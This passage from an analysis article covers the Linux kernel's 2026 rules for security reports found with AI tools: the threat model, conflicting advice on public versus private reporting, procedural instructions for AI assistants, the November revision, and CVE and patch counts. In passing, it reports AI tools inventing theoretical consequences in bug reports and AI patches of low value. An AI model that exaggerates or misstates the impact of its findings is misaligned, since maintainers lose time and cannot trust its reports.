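The threat model first sets out the kernel's default protections. Ordinary users can keep other ordinary users out of their files, memory and communications. Someone without administrator powers should not be able to crash the machine, change the kernel's configuration or gain extra powers. A bug that breaks one of these protections is a security bug, unless an attacker can use it only after breaking another protection, in which case it is merely a weakness.

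Much of the document lists what does not count as a security bug. It excludes bugs that affect only outdated kernels or experimental code, and anything that requires the administrator's account. It also excludes attacks that need noise-free laboratory conditions or billions of attempts, and most bugs that can be triggered only by mounting a damaged file system image. Tarreau gives the example of an attacker who builds a complete keyboard emulator to read seven bytes of leftover memory, which takes far more effort than the result is worth.

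Developers still want to hear about many of these problems, but they treat them as ordinary bugs. The threat model therefore moves reports to public lists, where other people can find them, but doesn't reduce the number of bugs that tools find. The security team can also link to it. Kroah-Hartman, who had complained of repeatedly explaining that the kernel trusts its hardware, can now point to an entry on fake USB devices.

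Tarreau thought AI tools especially needed this guidance, because many AI reports "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences". He wanted reporters to stick to facts they can verify, such as that a bug lets any user take control of the network settings, and to have their tool read the documentation when it assesses the impact. Corbet joked in reply that it would be nice to have "a shiny new document" to link to at that point in the text, and a later version includes the link.

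### Public, or private when unsure

The May text gives conflicting advice. It states the rule that AI-found bugs are public, and directly afterwards advises reporters who are unsure whether an issue qualifies as a security bug to "err on the side of reporting privately".

Suppose someone uses an LLM to find a bug that might let any user take over a machine. Under the AI rule, the report belongs on a public list, but under the next paragraph's advice, it should go to the private list if the reporter is unsure whether the attack would work on a properly configured system. The two instructions would be consistent if the advice on uncertainty applied only to bugs found without AI, but Tarreau did not write that.

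Other passages make the AI rule look weaker than "must" suggests. Under one, reporters should avoid public lists unless they have "good reasons" to consider the bug public, such as the use of AI tools. That reads more like permission than an obligation. Another recommends public lists for bugs that are "clearly trivial and publicly discoverable", which could imply that some AI-found bugs are neither.

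A cautious reporter would probably choose the private list because nobody can take back a public report, even though an unnecessary private one takes up some of the team's time.

The rule also relies on reporters saying that they used AI. Someone who wants private handling can leave this out, and the other rules make the omission harder to notice. Tarreau asked people to remove Markdown and configure their tools to write "concise, human-style reports", which hides the most obvious signs of AI use.

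### Instructions for AI assistants

A version of the Linux kernel documentation from between the May rules and the November revision makes use of Tarreau's observation that AI tools seem to read and follow it, with instructions for the assistants themselves. People who search for bugs with an AI assistant must at least have it read the security page and the threat model. It should then:

1. work on an up-to-date copy of the mainline and note the exact version;
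2. verify that the bug is real;
3. write a fix that compiles without warnings and passes the kernel's style checker;
4. record which earlier change introduced the bug;
5. look up the maintainers with the kernel's script.

The assistant "MUST" also prepare a plain-text report with the affected version, a description, the conditions that trigger the bug, and the reproducer or its status. It adds a temporary list of recipients at the top. The fix goes to the maintainers and a public list, while the report and reproducer go only to the maintainers. The person checks that their email program is set up properly, deletes the temporary list and sends the messages.

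If people's assistants follow these steps, the team should have much less forwarding to do, because reports will arrive with the right addresses. The exact version should also make it easier to recognise bugs that are already fixed. In the spring, the Linux kernel documentation required only some indication of the version. The later text rules out phrases such as "latest mainline", which refer to different code from one day to the next.

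The steps do not include searching for earlier reports or patches, although doing so would directly address Torvalds's complaint. An assistant could search the public archives for the affected file's name before its user sends anything.

The new instructions also contradicted an older part of the same page on where to send reports. The older part told reporters to hold back the reproducer because "the report will be posted to a public list", but the new instructions required their AI assistants to address the report only to the maintainers.

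The developers have not said how many reporters' tools follow the instructions. According to Rudra, Tarreau wrote in November that a fair number of reports to the security list showed the sender had never read the page. He suspected that people, or their tools, had found the list's address in the networking documentation or the guide to submitting patches without seeing the rules. His next set of patches removed the address from both.

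### The November revision

Torvalds merged 14 patches to the reporting guide for Linux 7.4-rc5 at the end of November. Tarreau explained that six months of small edits had left the guide inconsistent. According to Rudra, the largest patch only reorders paragraphs, and each of the others changes a single paragraph.

New reporters must now send one report, with a copy to the security team, and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. If they ignore this, they may get no reply. Under this rule, when someone's tool has produced 30 badly prepared reports, the team has to correct only one of them.

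Waiting can also create duplicates. Suppose, as in the earlier backlog example, that each unfixed bug has a one in twenty chance per day of being reported by someone else. After a week, other people would have reported about nine of the remaining 29 bugs, so the reporter would need to check all 29 again before sending them.

Developers used to ask reporters only for prompt replies to their questions. They now expect answers within seven days and will probably drop a report if the reporter takes longer. A reporter who hears nothing for a week can send the report again, marked as a repeat and copied to the security team.

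The revision also changes what "public" means for a bug found with AI. The table combines Tarreau's May text with the accounts of Rudra and Pogorelec.

| Part of the submission | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Encouraged, alongside the public report | Public, with a description but no details of how to exploit the bug |
| Full report | Public | Sent privately to maintainers, with a reference to the public fix |
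| Reproducer | Private, and only if a maintainer asks | Sent privately to maintainers with the report |

The instructions for AI assistants had already included the same division. One reason to post the fix publicly is that it gets more testing. Several groups of kernel developers run automatic tests on patches from the public lists, and an automated reviewer called Sashiko examines them too. A fix sent privately misses these checks and ends up on a public list anyway.

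Pogorelec quotes the guide's justification that keeping such a bug private "would protect nobody". The evidence from early May doesn't fully support that claim, because at least three quarters of the bugs on the security list then had only one known reporter. The guide also says that people who follow the procedure "will never be blamed for it", which may reassure those who worry about exposing users.

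The conflict over uncertain cases is now smaller. The advice to report privately when unsure remains, but the full report of an AI-found bug goes to maintainers privately in any case. An unsure reporter still has to decide whether to post the fix publicly, which matters because _SiCk needed only a public fix to write an attack program for Dirty Frag.

The revision has mixed effects on duplication. Someone who finds the same bug later can look for a public patch to the same file, and maintainers can match each private report with a patch. But other reporters see nothing until somebody has written a fix, and they may not recognise the bug from the patch's description, which leaves out how an attacker could exploit the bug. Once again, reporters also cannot see each other's full reports, which Torvalds had blamed for making the duplication worse.

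### What the vulnerability counts measure

The latest available duplicate count is from early May, so any judgement of the rules has to rely on figures that measure other things.

In September, Kroah-Hartman released a graph of the number of vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in each kernel version. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), there were about 500 per version from 6.9 to 6.19, around 1,000 from 7.0 onward, and more than 1,500 in 7.2. The widely reported figure of 2,000 was a projection for 7.3.

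The increase began before the May rules and continued after them. Linux 7.2 was probably the first version developed entirely under those rules, since work on it began in June. Tarreau did not design the rules to stop people finding real vulnerabilities, so the higher count does not mean the rules failed.

CVE totals barely reflect duplicate reports, because a bug that five people report still needs only one fix and one CVE number.

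Many of these vulnerabilities may never have passed through the security list. Over a development cycle of about nine weeks, 1,500 CVEs is more than 160 a week, but the list received only 35 to 70 reports a week in early 2026, and most of those described ordinary bugs. Either the list became much busier by the summer, or developers learned of most of the vulnerabilities in other ways. According to TechSpot, the vast majority have low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features.

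### Torvalds's remarks on the flood of fixes

The number of patches grew as well. In August, Torvalds called oversized release candidates a "new normal" and attributed the volume of fixes to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. People still wrote and submitted the patches. The Linux 7.4 merge window then brought in 19,671 changes, the most on record, according to a count by the news site Phoronix cited in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026).

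Such totals also include new features and routine clean-up, and AI's share is unclear. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* reported 615 changes in that September release candidate, but Torvalds did not explain its size beyond the joke.

On 8 November, Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, wrote that "various AI fixes" had driven much of another large release candidate. He planned to stop repeating this because "we can just take it for granted". Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) points out that he did not identify those fixes. Scripted one- and two-line edits that he had left over from the merge window also made the release look bigger.

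Torvalds then said that Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, had told him BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. BPF is the part of the kernel that runs small programs after checking that they are safe. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true" and might be a sign that the situation was starting to improve, though he thought most other areas had not reached that point.

Torvalds was more cautious than the Slashdot report, which said the worst might be over. He told readers not to expect this, but perhaps to hope for it.

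Even if Starovoitov is right, the claim is about the backlog rather than duplication. If BPF developers received ten reports in a week and fixed 12 bugs, they would be catching up even if two of the reports were duplicates. The number of patches is also a poor guide to the number of bugs fixed. Starovoitov contributed 40 changes to this release candidate, and 12 of them were to tests.

A shrinking backlog would still be good news, and duplicates might become rarer as it shrinks, but the reporting rules would be only part of the reason.

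### Competing patches on public lists

Public handling could also shift the duplication from reports to patches. Two people who would have privately reported the same bug may each post a patch for it instead. Reviewers then have to compare the patches and choose between them. This may lead to a better fix, but it can take longer than recognising a duplicate report.

Shortly before the rules changed, Chen posted a patch for Dirty Frag without having seen Kim's, which had been on the same public list for several days, so making the information public was not enough to prevent the duplicate.

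Later complaints show that public lists are under pressure, but they don't show that duplicates are the cause. In the July notice *Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs*, kernel maintainers complained that newcomers were sending worthless AI patches to several lists at once, including those for networking and BPF. They said they would ignore fixes without a reproducer. In November, a reviewer of the kernel's memory management code stepped down, saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Neither complaint includes a count of patches that fix the same bug.

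Outsiders could count competing patches, meaning patches by different people for the same bug, because the patches are public. Under the rules, anyone who proposes a fix for an AI-found bug must name the earlier change that introduced it. A researcher could look for patches by different people that name the same change and alter the same function within a few days. Someone would then have to read the matches to check that they fix the same bug, since one faulty change can introduce several. Repeating the count for each month since the spring would show whether competing patches became more common after the rules changed.
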